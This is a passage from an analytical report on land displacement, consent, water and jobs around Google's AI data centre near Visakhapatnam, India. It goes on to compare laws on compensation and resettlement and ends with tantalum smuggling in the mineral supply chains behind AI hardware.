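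Officials also promised each household a contract job. Almost eight months after giving up her land, Kondamma said the families had received only cash, and not all of it. The official survey recorded 1.6 of the two acres she farmed. At ₹4 million an acre, the unrecorded 0.4 acres would have been worth ₹1.6 million. Ramakrishna's family gave up four acres and received payment for two.

₹4 million an acre equals 50 years of Kondamma's earnings from an acre. If she could invest it at 2% above inflation, it would yield ₹80,000 a year indefinitely, enough to replace that cash income. But families divide the money between their children, repay debts and build houses, and they have to buy food they used to grow. Farm labour or other daily wage work pays about ₹300 a day, so one person would need to work 533 days to earn what two acres brought in each year.

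The money also buys less land than it would have before Google came. A property developer told The Federal that farmland values in the village had doubled in many cases.

E.A.S. Sarma, a former senior civil servant who campaigns against the project, said in Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google's India AI hub* (2026) that the price was less than a fifth of market value. If he meant the full ₹5 million, the land would have to be worth more than ₹25 million an acre, which seems too high. Brokers had offered villagers ₹11.5 million, and Sarma's estimate fits that offer better if he used the basic rate of ₹2 million. Judged by the brokers' offer, the families received between a third and a half of the land's value. But they could not legally sell the land, so they couldn't count on a broker paying that much, and the local legislator accused such middlemen of misleading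 farmers.

Google and its partners could easily have paid more for the land. At ₹5 million an acre, the 110.61 acres of assigned land cost about $5.5 million, or 0.04% of the $15 billion investment.

### Consent and pressure

In late 2025 the local legislator said more than 60% of the farmers had submitted consent documents. According to *Tarluvada IT Hub* (Yasaswini, 2026), officials later said 51 people with assigned plots had consented in writing. That would be every family in Ramakrishna's count.

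The two women's account makes these signatures less convincing. In mid-2025, officials offered to survey the plots and correct the land records, as the families had requested for decades. The families agreed, and Ramakrishna said officials then used the measurements to calculate compensation without telling them why. The families learned from other villagers that the company was Google.

Fifteen of the 50 or so families gave in early, some because they wanted the money. According to Ramakrishna, officials warned the others that the government could take the land anyway and that anyone who refused would get no compensation. Ramakrishna opposes the project, but the conditions attached to the plots make her account plausible. Patil also reports that Dalit farmers said nobody had consulted them, and that villagers from other castes had negotiated the surrender of their land.

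The Wire's *How data centres are displacing Dalit communities from their land* reported that Kondamma once vowed never to give up her plot. In October 2026 Yasaswini still described her as refusing, but in the BehanBox interview she said the land was gone.

Farmers in Tarluvada seem to have agreed to give up their land under pressure, including the threat of compulsory acquisition. BehanBox describes police intimidation, and an opposition party claimed that police detained its leaders when they went to meet the farmers. There is little sign that the authorities removed farmers by physical force, and the reports don't describe soldiers or bulldozers clearing homes, as happened around Kolwezi. The families still live in the village, so their displacement is economic.

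Some farmers were glad to accept. Bali Venkatraju, who said he had given up 11 acres, expected his income to double, his children to get jobs and his remaining land to rise in value. The rise in land prices helps farmers like him who have other fields, but not a family that gave up its only two acres. Others have at least improved their housing. Jacobin's *The Human Cost of Google’s AI Expansion* shows a woman outside the house her family is building with its compensation.

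Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu said the state had raised its rates at farmers' request, which it doesn't do for other projects. He also accused people of obstructing the project on behalf of politicians, according to The Business Standard's *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests*. One court case reportedly used the name of a dead farmer, and other farmers said someone had filed cases in their names without their knowledge.

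Google has said much more about water and electricity than about the land. Neither Google nor Adani replied to an invitation to respond to the displacement allegations, according to the Business and Human Rights Center's *India*.

### Environmental clearance in nine days

Two Adani companies applied for environmental clearance for Tarluvada and Rambilli on 9 April 2026. A state committee discussed the applications the next day, and the state's environmental authority approved both on 18 April. Naidu laid the foundation stone ten days later.

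The process could be this quick because India's environmental rules have no separate category for data centres, as Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) points out. The authority treated each centre as an ordinary building project and chose a category that requires neither a full environmental impact report nor a public hearing for projects with less than 150,000 square metres of floor space. The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* reports that each application gave a floor space of around 149,000 square metres.

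Assessing the two sites separately makes some sense for noise or dust, since they are in different districts, but less for electricity, since both centres will draw on the same grid. Floor space is also a poor guide to a data centre's effects. Together, the two projects need about 1,626 megawatts of power and more than 350 backup diesel generators.

The floor space also raises doubts about how much land the project needed. Even if every building at Tarluvada has only one storey, the buildings would cover about 37 acres, a seventh of the site. Kondamma said the farmers had asked officials to use the 100 or so vacant acres and leave them the rest. Substations, roads, cooling equipment and later phases also need space, and some of the vacant land may be too steep. But a public hearing would have given the farmers a chance to make the company explain why it couldn't use only the vacant land.

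The clearance document acknowledges that almost 90% of the Tarluvada site lies in a reserve forest. The authority discounted this because an official map showed no forest there and the district forest officer did not object. The state had also granted farm plots on the site, so its land records appear to be in poor condition. Sarma argues that the national environment ministry should have assessed the project because a wildlife sanctuary lies about 1.5 km away. The state says the sanctuary is farther away than the law requires and denies rushing the approval.

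The third site received its clearance on 10 June. BehanBox reports that satellite images showed land being cleared there in February, before the company had applied for clearance. Thyagarajan reports in *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* that a former city councillor has appealed against the decision, saying that the site is just uphill from a drinking-water reservoir and that construction could block seven streams that feed it.

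### How much water the centres may use

Many residents of Visakhapatnam fear that the data centres will make water shortages worse, because the city needs 480 million litres a day and receives about 410 million. Arab News reported that the project might use millions of litres a day, but the permits for Tarluvada and Rambilli list 501,000 litres a day. Of this, 446,000 litres would be fresh water, about 0.1% of the city's supply.

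The difference between the estimates depends mostly on cooling. BehanBox says a 100-megawatt centre can use up to 2 million litres of water a day, and at that rate these two centres would need more than 32 million. But Google plans to cool the servers with air, so the larger estimates don't fit its design. According to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026), Alexander Smith, who runs Google's infrastructure and energy in the Asia-Pacific region, said the company chose air cooling after its own assessment found pressure on the local water supply.

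The water could still matter locally. By BehanBox's figures for household use, 446,000 litres would supply about 1,450 households, more than twice as many as Tarluvada had in 2011. Under the permits, the water will come from the state's rural water department. But the state later said no rural or residential water would be used, according to Aaj TV's *Google's $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026), a Reuters report. The state needs to say where the water will come from instead. The permit figures also leave out the third site, where the main worry is damage to the reservoir.

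Air cooling usually uses more electricity than water cooling, which can shift the harm to people living near power stations. In Ennore, near Chennai, fishers say that hot water and waste from coal plants have reduced their catches for decades. The Wire reports that the government closed an ageing plant there in 2017 but is now building a new one on the same site, partly to supply data centres. Demand from data centres could therefore reduce the fishers' income further, even if none is built near them.

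### Protests and the position in late 2026

In July 2026, opponents of the project rallied on a beach in Visakhapatnam, and activists and children marched through the city with banners reading "We cannot drink DATA". A video of Tarluvada women refusing to give up their land had already spread widely on Instagram before Meta restricted it in India, citing government orders.

The Human Rights Forum, an Indian civil rights group, has filed three cases at the national environmental court. A separate petition in the state's High Court seeks a halt to construction until the government carries out full environmental studies, and the return of the 160 acres at Adavivaram to a Hindu temple. Pratap's *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment* reports that in August the state told the judges it was acting within the law and taking care to protect the environment. Even if the petition fails,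 the temple is in a better position than the farmers, because the state leased the temple's land but sold the farmers' land.

The cases have not stopped work at the site. Workers were clearing forest and farmland in October, and Naidu announced in November that the centre would open on 15 August 2028 (Aruna (2026), in *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). By contrast, an authority in Finland recently ordered Google to halt work at two data centre sites until it completed environmental assessments.

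In November, two farmers in Bhogapuram won local council seats after campaigning against a proposed Reliance data centre, Meenakshi and Singaravel report in *From US midterms to AP local body polls*.

### Jobs, farms and tax

The state says the Google project could create up to 188,000 jobs. The Human Rights Forum, citing the companies' documents, says the three sites will have only 1,725 permanent jobs. Both figures could be right, because the larger one presumably includes construction, suppliers and businesses that grow because of the hub. But 1,725 is much more plausible for the data centres themselves, since a $3.1 billion data centre planned nearby is expected to employ at most 1,000 people, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026).

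Even the lower figure gives about 2.9 permanent jobs an acre, while the assigned plots supported about one family for every two acres. So the data centres will probably employ more people per acre than the farms did, even if several members of each family worked the land. But few of these jobs are likely to go to the farmers, because data centres mainly need engineers and technicians, and fewer than half of Tarluvada's residents could read and write in 2011.

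Researchers from the Digital Empowerment Foundation spent eight months studying two places near data centres in the neighbouring state of Telangana. Local people had hoped for jobs but mostly found low-paid ones in security and maintenance, according to APC's *Seeding change*. The villagers may find much the same. Kondamma expects to, and asked whether the promised work would be cleaning.

Construction employs more people with little schooling than running the centres does, but most of that work will end when the centres open. *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Google and the state announced plans in December 2026 for hardware assembly, logistics and support for small firms. If the factories are built, assembly could suit local workers better than running servers.

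The incentives are large for so few permanent jobs. The Human Rights Forum puts them at ₹230 billion, or about $1.3 million for each job. The Federal cites a projection that the project will add about ₹105 billion a year to the state's economy between 2028 and 2032. If the state collected a tenth of that in tax, it would take about 22 years to recover the incentives.

That calculation overstates the state's loss if Google would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the state would then have collected no tax from the project anyway. Telangana and other states offer similar deals, so Andhra Pradesh may have needed to give up some revenue to win the project. For India as a whole, though, bidding between states mostly moves money from governments to companies. The farmers in Tarluvada gain from the tax revenue only if the state spends some of it on them.

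### Cerrillos, Caucaia and Mumbai

Data centre disputes elsewhere have had very different consequences for local people.

| Place | Homes lost | Land lost | Water lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada, India | None reported | Farm plots of about 50 Dalit families, plus untitled land | None shown so far |
| Cerrillos, Chile | None | None | None, because Google hasn't built the centre |
| Caucaia, Brazil | None known | Disputed, because the Anacé people claim the area | Feared |
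| Jai Bhim Nagar, Mumbai | 504 | The settlement's site | Not a main issue |

In Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, residents organised against a $200 million Google data centre after learning about it in 2019. The site was above an aquifer that supplies local communities, and the centre would have used a lot of water for cooling during a severe drought. Rüsberg reports in *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests* that Google abandoned its original design and still hadn't built the centre seven years later. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) originally said the centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's residents, but she corrected this because the official figures behind it had confused litres with cubic metres.

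In Caucaia, in north-eastern Brazil, the Anacé people oppose a data centre planned for TikTok near the port of Pecém. The area has wind power and is close to the undersea cables at Fortaleza. The Anacé say the site is part of their traditional territory and that the authorities approved the project without consulting them. Brazil was still deciding on their land claim when the dispute began in 2025, so whether they have lost land depends partly on that decision.

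The most violent case is in Mumbai, but its connection to a data centre is less clear. In June 2024 the authorities demolished Jai Bhim Nagar, a settlement of about 650 mostly Dalit households beside a township that the Hiranandani Group developed. BehanBox counts 504 demolished homes, perhaps because some households shared a building. Police arrested at least 57 people. Investigators appointed by the Bombay High Court later found that the commission that ordered the demolition had no authority to do so, and that the eviction broke a ban on clearing homes during the monsoon.

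Hiranandani plans a new data centre in the area. BehanBox reports that it will be in Jai Bhim Nagar itself, while The Wire says only that it will be inside the township. Land in Mumbai is so valuable that a developer could have wanted the site for other reasons. The court case continues, and most residents have left. Shrimati Chauhan, who had lived there for more than 30 years, has stayed with her family in a shelter of bamboo poles and plastic sheets.

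## Laws on consent, compensation and resettlement

A family that gives up its only field for cash is often poorer a few years later, even when the price looked fair. The sociologist Michael Cernea, a former World Bank adviser, compared studies of dams, mines and other projects to find out why. He identified eight ways displacement makes people poor: they can lose their land, jobs, homes and use of shared resources such as forests and pasture, slip down the economic scale, fall ill, go hungry, and see their communities break up. Another researcher, Mahapatra, suggested adding children's missed schooling.

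Cash for a plot directly replaces only the land, and only if the family can find another plot to buy. Companies and governments seldom pay for shared resources, because no single family owns them. Pandey and colleagues studied seven projects in the Indian state of Odisha and found that none had compensated people for common land. A family with nowhere to graze its goats has to sell them, and then has nothing left to sell when a child falls ill. If its old neighbours have scattered, it may also have nobody to borrow from.

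Compensation rules can also exclude some members of a family. Agnihotri found that in Odisha an unmarried man qualified for land compensation at 18, but an unmarried woman only at 30.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-lending arm, sets *Performance Standards* for the companies it finances. These accept cash compensation where people don't live off the land, where a project takes only a small part of a farm, or where people can easily buy land and housing nearby. Otherwise, the IFC gives priority to replacement land and warns that cash alone is "frequently insufficient to restore livelihoods".

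### Comparing a lump sum with the income from a plot

Suppose a plot earns a family $1,000 a year after expenses, and a company offers $15,000 for it. Comparing the two requires a discount rate, here the yearly return above inflation that the family could earn by investing the money. An income that continues indefinitely is worth the yearly amount divided by this rate.

| | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
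| Value today of $1,000 a year | $33,300 | $10,000 |
| The $15,000 offer as a share of that value | 45% | 150% |
| Yearly income from investing $15,000 | $450 | $1,500 |

If the family can safely earn at most 3% on the payment, it replaces less than half of what they have lost, even though a company that expects to earn 10% on its investments will consider its offer generous. If the family keeps spending $1,000 a year, the money will run out after about 20 years, and the children will have no money or land to inherit.

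The higher rate is right for some families. A family that owes $15,000 at 10% interest saves $1,500 a year by repaying the debt, so the sale leaves it better off.

The $1,000 also includes what the family earns from its own labour. If its members could earn $400 working the same hours elsewhere, the land accounts for only $600 a year, which is worth $20,000 at 3%. If there is no other work, they lose the full $1,000. Fair compensation should therefore be higher where jobs are scarce, but land prices there are often lower.

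### India's 2013 land acquisition act

India's main protection is the Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition, Rehabilitation and Resettlement Act of 2013. It applies when a government uses compulsory powers to acquire land for itself or for a company.

The government must first commission a social impact assessment, with a public hearing in the affected area. An expert group reviews the assessment and can recommend abandoning the project, but the government can still go ahead if it records its reasons in writing. If the government doesn't formally announce the acquisition within 12 months of the review, it normally has to start again with a new assessment.

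The consent required depends on who will use the land. At least 80% of affected landowning families must agree if the land is for a private company, and 70% if it is for a partnership between the state and a company. The government doesn't need consent for its own projects. Families on land that the state assigned to them count towards the threshold, so the Dalit farmers of Tarluvada would have had a say. Tenants and farm labourers aren't counted, though the act entitles many of them to resettlement benefits. In a village with 100 landowning families and 100 families of labourers, 80 landowning families can therefore agree to a sale in which everyone loses their work.

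The government must pay before it takes possession. Compensation can reach four times market value in the countryside and twice in towns. But officials calculate market value from registered sales and official minimum prices, and buyers often under-report prices to save tax. If the records show ₹1 million an acre for land that sells for ₹5 million, even four times the recorded value is too little to buy a similar field.

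States have found several ways around the act. Andhra Pradesh amended it to exempt rural infrastructure and projects in industrial corridors from the assessment and the consent requirement. BehanBox reports that states can also avoid these steps by giving companies land from a government land bank. Another method is land pooling, in which owners hand over their land and later receive smaller plots with roads and services. When Andhra Pradesh used pooling for its planned capital, Amaravati, tenant farmers without formal title got nothing.

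These exceptions seem to have become the norm for data centres. Researchers told BehanBox that no data centre proposed or under construction in India had a documented social impact assessment. A family can challenge a decision in court, but usually only after losing its land. One man from Mekaguda in Telangana, who trained as an engineer, is suing for fair compensation while working as a security officer at a data centre.

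### The Forest Rights Act

Under the 2013 act, officials identify the people with rights to a site after the government has chosen it, but India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets people who live on forest land claim it before anyone proposes a project. They submit claims to the gram sabha, the assembly of all adult villagers. As Patil explains, they can claim land individually or as a group, and the assembly accepts oral testimony and customary knowledge as evidence. Committees at higher levels of government then decide on the claims, and until they do, the government may not evict the people living on the land.

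This procedure suits people with no written record of their rights, but it applies only to forest land. Members of officially recognised tribes must have occupied the land before 13 December 2005. Anyone else must also belong to a community that had lived in the forest and depended on it for 75 years before that date. Most of the Tarluvada site lies in a reserve forest, but its Dalit farmers couldn't meet the 75-year test with the grants they received in the 1970s and would need evidence of a much older connection to the forest.

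### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have stronger protection under international law. The ILO's *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention, 1989 (No. 169)* came into force in September 1991 and binds the countries that have ratified it, most of them in Latin America. Governments must consult Indigenous peoples through their own institutions and try to reach agreement. Before moving people from their land, a government must seek their free and informed consent. If they refuse, it can still move them, but only after a legal procedure, such as a public inquiry, in which they can put their case. India hasn't ratified the convention. Brazil has, so the Anacé people can use it to challenge the data centre in Caucaia.

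The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples goes further in its wording, but it is not a treaty. Article 10 prohibits relocation without consent. Under Article 32, governments must consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent before approving any project that affects their land. Many governments interpret this as a duty to seek consent in good faith, which would let them approve a project even if they don't get it, while many Indigenous organisations interpret it as a right to refuse. Bixcul and Chakma argue in *Indigenous Peoples and the Mineral Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* that, for AI infrastructure, Indigenous peoples need the authority "to say yes, say no, or determine the conditions".

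Bixcul and Chakma also argue that mining companies should get consent earlier, before they collect or use data about Indigenous land. Exploration companies now use AI to search old maps, reports and satellite data for signs of ore. One of them, KoBold Metals, plans to produce about 300,000 tonnes of copper a year from a deposit in Zambia. Earlier consent would give people a say before a company has spent heavily on drilling and has a strong reason to continue. This would be hard to enforce, though, because a company can buy satellite images without visiting the area.

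In July 2026, Indigenous leaders warned the UN that the rapid growth of AI data centres threatened their rights, and asked for help protecting their lands. Gabay (2026), in *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*, reports that their peoples' main concerns include pressure on water and inadequate consultation. Some Indigenous communities have welcomed data centres for the economic benefits, and an Indigenous-led one is planned in Alberta, Canada. A right to consent lets communities accept such projects as well as refuse them.

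Most of the people displaced in the earlier cases would gain little from these rules. The Dalit farmers of Tarluvada and the city residents of Kolwezi are marginalised, but governments don't generally recognise them as Indigenous.

### Performance Standard 5

The IFC's Performance Standard 5 covers displaced people whether or not they are Indigenous, and it takes effect through loans. More than 150 organisations, including commercial banks and export credit agencies, have adopted the IFC's standards, according to the Bank Information Center's *Reforming IFC Performance Standard 5 on Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement* (2026), a joint submission by civil society groups. A technology company that pays for a data centre with its own money doesn't have to follow the standards.

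The standard puts most duties on the borrowing company:

1. Before settling the design, the company considers alternatives that would displace fewer people.
2. It carries out a census of those affected. A public cut-off date prevents newcomers from moving in to claim compensation.
3. It writes a resettlement plan if people will lose their homes, or a livelihood plan if they will lose only land or income.
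4. It offers replacement land or pays the full replacement cost, which is the market value plus the costs of buying, with no deduction for the age of a building. People without any legal claim to the land receive compensation for houses, crops and other improvements, and help to restore their income.
5. With few exceptions, it takes the land only after making the compensation available.
6. It monitors the results and, for large or complicated cases, may have to commission an outside audit.

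If a government handles the resettlement and its measures are too weak, the company must draw up a plan to fill the gaps, as far as officials allow. People who think the company has broken the rules can complain to it first, and then to the IFC's ombudsman, which can mediate or investigate but can't order anyone to pay.

The standard does not apply to an ordinary market sale, which the owner is free to refuse. It treats even a negotiated sale as involuntary if the buyer can ask the state to acquire the land compulsorily. For this reason, the sales in Tarluvada would fall under the standard, even though the farmers consented in writing.

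The Bank Information Center submission criticises the IFC for accepting a government's decision to expropriate land without checking whether the project serves the public. It also criticises the IFC's standard for having no firm rule on displacement that happens before the IFC gets involved, which gives developers an incentive to clear the site first and apply for a loan later. The World Bank's standard for the projects it finances does cover land taken in anticipation of a project.

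Another weakness is the test for when a company has done enough. The World Bank's *ESF Guidance Note 5* aims to restore livelihoods "in real terms", meaning after inflation. The IFC has a similar aim, but a company's duty to people who lost only their livelihood ends once it has carried out its plan and given them "adequate opportunity" to re-establish themselves. A company that trains 100 farmers as tailors could argue that all 100 had the opportunity, even if only ten find customers. The submission calls for the duty to continue until living standards are higher than before the project.

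### How often incomes recover

The record of resettlement is poor, at least for large dams. The anthropologist Thayer Scudder compared 50 of them in *The Future of Large Dams* (2005) and had enough information to judge how resettled people's living standards changed at 44. They fell at 36, recovered at five and improved at three.

At the Kiambere dam in Kenya, Mburugu found that displaced families' farms shrank from an average of 13 hectares to 6, maize yields per hectare fell by 68%, and family income fell by 82%. At an irrigation project in Mauritania, only 200 of 881 displaced families rebuilt their houses, and the rest lived in tents or under tarpaulins for two years or longer. Fernandes estimated that development projects across India had displaced about 20 million people in roughly four decades, and that as many as 75% of them never recovered their livelihoods.

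These results may be too pessimistic for a data centre today. Most of the projects are decades old, and a dam can flood an entire valley, leaving little replacement farmland nearby. Researchers may also choose troubled projects to study. A drought or a fall in crop prices at the time of a move can also distort comparisons of incomes before and after it. But with 36 failures out of 44, the record would probably still be poor even if these errors were large.

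Complaints to development banks are more recent evidence but less representative of the typical project. Accountability bodies received 517 complaints that mentioned displacement, according to Accountability Console's *IFC's Safeguard for Forced Displacement Needs a Makeover* (2026). More than 85 concerned projects with IFC support, and 38% of those closed without any documented remedy. Some of these complaints may have been unfounded, but many displaced people never complain, and a documented remedy doesn't mean that anyone's income recovered.

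The IFC ombudsman's investigation of the Tata Mundra coal power plant in India shows how lenders can avoid their own rules. The IFC invested $450 million in the plant in 2008. Fishing communities complained in 2011 that construction was blocking their access to the shore and polluting the water. In 2013, the ombudsman found that the IFC had avoided resettlement planning by treating the fishers' settlements as "temporary" and their loss of sandbars as "partial". The IFC largely rejected or played down the findings. The ombudsman closed the case in October 2025, acknowledging that the problems remained unresolved.

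Complaints have achieved more at a bauxite mine in Guinea, where the IFC helped finance an expansion in 2016. In 2019, 540 people from 13 villages complained that the mining company, CBG, had taken their ancestral land without proper compensation. In mediation, the company agreed to pay for land it had taken since 2016. But a satellite study for the villagers' supporters found that only about 10% of the land CBG mined between 1997 and 2019 had been even partly restored.

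### Recording claims before choosing a site

Patil proposes extending the Forest Rights Act's method to data centres, so that states record everyone's claims before allotting land to a company. This would have helped in Tarluvada, where families say the official survey missed part of their land. It would also help people who farm without title. A cut-off date like the IFC's could discourage false claims.

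A village assembly may not protect its poorest members. In Tarluvada, villagers from other castes reportedly bargained away Dalit land, and they could dominate an assembly too. Each family would need to be able to make its own claim and to appeal to someone outside the village.

Sturman, Kemp and colleagues propose a similar idea for mining in *Charting A People-centred Minerals Strategy To Safeguard Indigenous And Land-connected Communities*. They want the G20 countries to map where mineral deposits overlap with social and environmental risks. They say that 69% of the world's critical mineral reserves are on the land of Indigenous and other land-connected peoples. But the study they cite, by Owen and colleagues, found that 69% of mining projects were on or near such land, which is a weaker claim. The map would still be useful if governments consulted it before issuing exploration licences.

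### Public hearings and assessment of whole projects

Patil also wants public consultation for every data centre above a certain size. Developers can design around a threshold based on floor space, as two of the Visakhapatnam applications suggest. A threshold based on electricity use would be harder to avoid, because a developer can't run the same servers on much less power.

Her proposed cumulative assessment would stop companies from splitting a project between sites to stay under the limit. If the limit were 500 megawatts, three 400-megawatt centres with the same owner would count as one 1,200-megawatt project. The assessment wouldn't cover the combined effect of several companies building in one district. A state could address this by assessing the district's water and power supply once, before inviting any companies.

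A hearing gives people information and a chance to object, but no right to refuse, so officials can hear objections and still approve the project. Hearings would help most if the law also required the consent of the people affected, or if courts could enforce a duty on the authority to answer their objections.

### Leases and revenue shares

The Bank Information Center submission asks companies to negotiate lasting benefits with communities, such as a share of revenue, and to restore and return land after use. With regular payments, a family can't spend 30 years of rent at once or lose it all in a bad investment, as it could with a lump sum.

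A lease can also be better for both sides because companies and poor families have different discount rates. Instead of buying the plot in the earlier example for $15,000, the company could pay rent of $1,500 a year for 30 years, rising with inflation. At the company's rate of 10%, the lease costs about $14,100 in today's money, slightly less than buying. At the family's rate of 3%, the same rent is worth about $29,400, almost twice the cash offer. The family also gets the land back at the end, which is useful if the land can still grow crops.

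The main risk with rent is that the company stops paying. Developers often put each project in a separate subsidiary, which can go bankrupt while the parent company survives. A bond or a guarantee from the parent would reduce this risk. Rent also doesn't help a family that urgently needs to repay a debt, so people should be able to take part of the money upfront.

For data centres, a fixed rent is safer than a share of revenue. If Google owns a centre and uses it for its own services, there may be no outside customer whose payments show how much the centre earns. Villagers near a copper mine can more easily check a payment per tonne, because copper has a world price.

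Andhra Pradesh's 1977 law bars farmers from renting out assigned land. For them to earn rent from it, the state would have to change the law, or lease out the land itself and pass on the rent. It has already leased temple land to the same project.

### Moratoria

BehanBox reports that resistance from communities and legislators has paused or redirected data centres in the United States, Ireland and the Netherlands. A moratorium, or temporary ban on new projects, gives a government time to write rules before companies acquire more land, and it strengthens residents' position in negotiations.

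A pause can also move construction elsewhere. A company that can't build near Dublin may build near Visakhapatnam, where farmers have less power to object. Pauses in rich countries could therefore increase displacement in the Global South, though nobody has measured whether they do. Within India, a ban in one state would probably benefit its neighbours. A national pause would be more effective, especially if it ended once specific rules were in force.

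### Whether the rules drive investment away

Governments fear that companies will go elsewhere if consent and assessment take too long. This fear is more reasonable for data centres than for mines. Months after Andhra Pradesh won the Google project, Telangana announced a ₹600 billion (about $6 billion) data centre for Amazon. Mining companies have fewer alternatives, although they can invest in another country's deposits first.

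Delay probably matters more to a data centre company than the price of land, which was a tiny part of the budget in Tarluvada. A company racing to open an AI centre could lose a great deal by waiting an extra year.

Supporters of stronger rules reply that conflict causes delays too. The Bank Information Center argues in its submission that a significant number of projects without broad local support are cancelled, though it gives no figure. In Cerrillos, Google still hadn't built its data centre seven years after residents began to organise.

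Whether consultation saves time depends on how much conflict it prevents. Suppose a data centre will earn $100 million a year. Consultation would delay its opening by six months and cost $50 million in lost earnings, while a serious conflict would delay it by two years and cost $200 million. Consultation pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of such a conflict by more than 25 percentage points.

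Companies may have a commercial reason to consult residents who can block a project. In Visakhapatnam, protests and court cases haven't stopped construction, so the company has less to gain from consultation. The people with the least power therefore most need a legal right to be heard, because companies have the least commercial reason to consult them.

Governments that want data centres could avoid much of the delay by recording land claims, assessing water and power supplies, and asking villages for their terms before offering sites to companies. Investors could then proceed quickly on land whose users had already agreed to lease it. National minimum standards would stop Indian states from competing by weakening their protections, though companies could still choose another country.

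## Rules on mineral supply chains and exports

A company that buys a server can learn, at best, which smelters may have processed the tantalum in it and whether an auditor approved their records. It can't trace the metal to a mine, because smelting mixes ore from many mines and destroys the chemical evidence of its origin. Origin therefore has to be checked before the ore is smelted.

### From the pit to the company report

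Suppose a digger at a licensed mine in Rwanda fills a 50 kg bag with tantalum ore (coltan).

1. An official from Rwanda's mining agency puts a numbered tag on the bag to link it to the mine. Most tags have come from ITSCI, an industry scheme that began around 2010.
2. An exporter in Kigali, the capital, buys the bag, has a laboratory measure its tantalum content and ships it through Tanzania or Kenya.
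3. A trading company, often in the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong, buys the shipment and sells it to a smelter, usually in China.
4. The smelter turns the ore into tantalum powder or wire. Auditors from a programme run by the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, check how the smelter investigates its suppliers.
5. A manufacturer makes the tantalum into capacitors, which go into servers. Suppliers tell their customers which smelters they use, and the brand at the end of the chain compiles a list.

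Auditors concentrate on smelters because there are few of them. Eight smelters processed most of the coltan that Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025, according to *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by the campaign group Global Witness.

### How smuggled coltan gets a Rwandan tag

The investigation used customs data and interviews with more than 70 people. It found that smugglers were bringing coltan across the border from Rubaya, which the M23 rebels hold, and getting Rwandan tags for it. One smuggler said he could phone the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. Another trader received his tags in a Congolese border town. In at least two cases, the buyers attached the tags themselves.

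Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan. Global Witness reports direct evidence that five of them bought ore from Rubaya.

| Exporter | Buyer of its coltan | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Kanzamin | Halcyon (UAE) | Halcyon confirmed buying from Kanzamin but denied that the coltan came from Rubaya. Kanzamin didn't reply. |
| Boss Mining Solution | Novacore (UAE) | Novacore said it had visited the exporter and "found no anomalies", and that the shipments came from Rwanda. Boss didn't reply. |
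| African Panther Resources | Traxys (Luxembourg) | Traxys strongly denied buying Congolese coltan. It said it had traced the ore to Rwandan mines and stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025. African Panther had denied earlier allegations but didn't answer the new ones. |
| Sunrise Metal Company | Chinese smelters | Three of the smelters denied buying conflict coltan. Sunrise didn't reply. |
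| Philbert Trading Minerals | Halcyon, until February 2025 | Halcyon said it had permanently stopped dealing with Philbert. Philbert didn't reply. |

ITSCI said its incident reports and suspensions showed that its system was working. But suspended exporters can be easy to replace. After ITSCI suspended Sunrise in April 2025, a new company with the same address immediately began exporting to three of Sunrise's customers. The new company worked with a rival tagging scheme, Better Mining, which denies having tagged any conflict coltan.

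Trade figures support the claim of large-scale smuggling, but they don't establish the exact amount. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025. UN experts estimated that more than 120 tonnes a month came from Rubaya between May and October 2024. ITSCI doubts this estimate because 120 tonnes a month from May to December would total 960 tonnes, but the exports it tagged grew by only about 300 tonnes that year.

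Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high before M23 captured the mines, so the increase in exports understates the total amount smuggled. Some coltan may also have left Rwanda unrecorded. China reported importing 715 tonnes more coltan from Rwanda in 2024 than in 2023, over twice the increase in Rwanda's own export figures. However, a smelter in Thailand stopped buying Rwandan coltan at the end of 2023, so some of China's increase may be coltan that the smelter would otherwise have bought.

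A chemical "fingerprint" test developed by German researchers could settle many of these disputes by identifying where ore came from. Rwanda questions the test's reliability and has refused to use it. Rwanda also doesn't publish production figures for each mine.

### Why the smelters passed their audits

All eight smelters passed RMI's audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness says at least four of them had probably processed coltan from Rubaya.

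Auditors are supposed to check whether a mine could have produced what it sold. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a year, but its paperwork shows sales of 8 tonnes to each of three smelters. Each smelter's auditor sees a plausible 8 tonnes. Only someone with all three sets of records would see that the sales total 24 tonnes, and auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine or how much.

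RMI rejected the claim that its audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free, calling it unfounded. It said that ore can stay in storage for a long time, more than a year in at least one case, so a shipment from 2024 might not be audited until 2026. That could explain why an audit missed a particular shipment, but it wouldn't help the auditors in the example above.

### What the brands said

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Sony, Toyota, Ericsson and other companies list smelters that Global Witness links to Rubaya. A listing doesn't prove that a company's products contain Rubaya tantalum, since the smelters also buy ore from elsewhere. Halcyon similarly says nobody has shown that any particular shipment it bought came from Rubaya. The evidence that smugglers obtain tags is much stronger than the evidence that any particular server contains Rubaya tantalum.

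Toyota and Sony cited their sourcing policies and supplier checks. Ericsson said the smelters had passed RMI's audits and that it would review the cases. Samsung, whose Philippine subsidiaries received shipments from one of the smelters, also cited an RMI audit and said it had no concerns. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Vodafone, Panasonic and LG Display did not reply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's collection of responses, *DRC* (2026).

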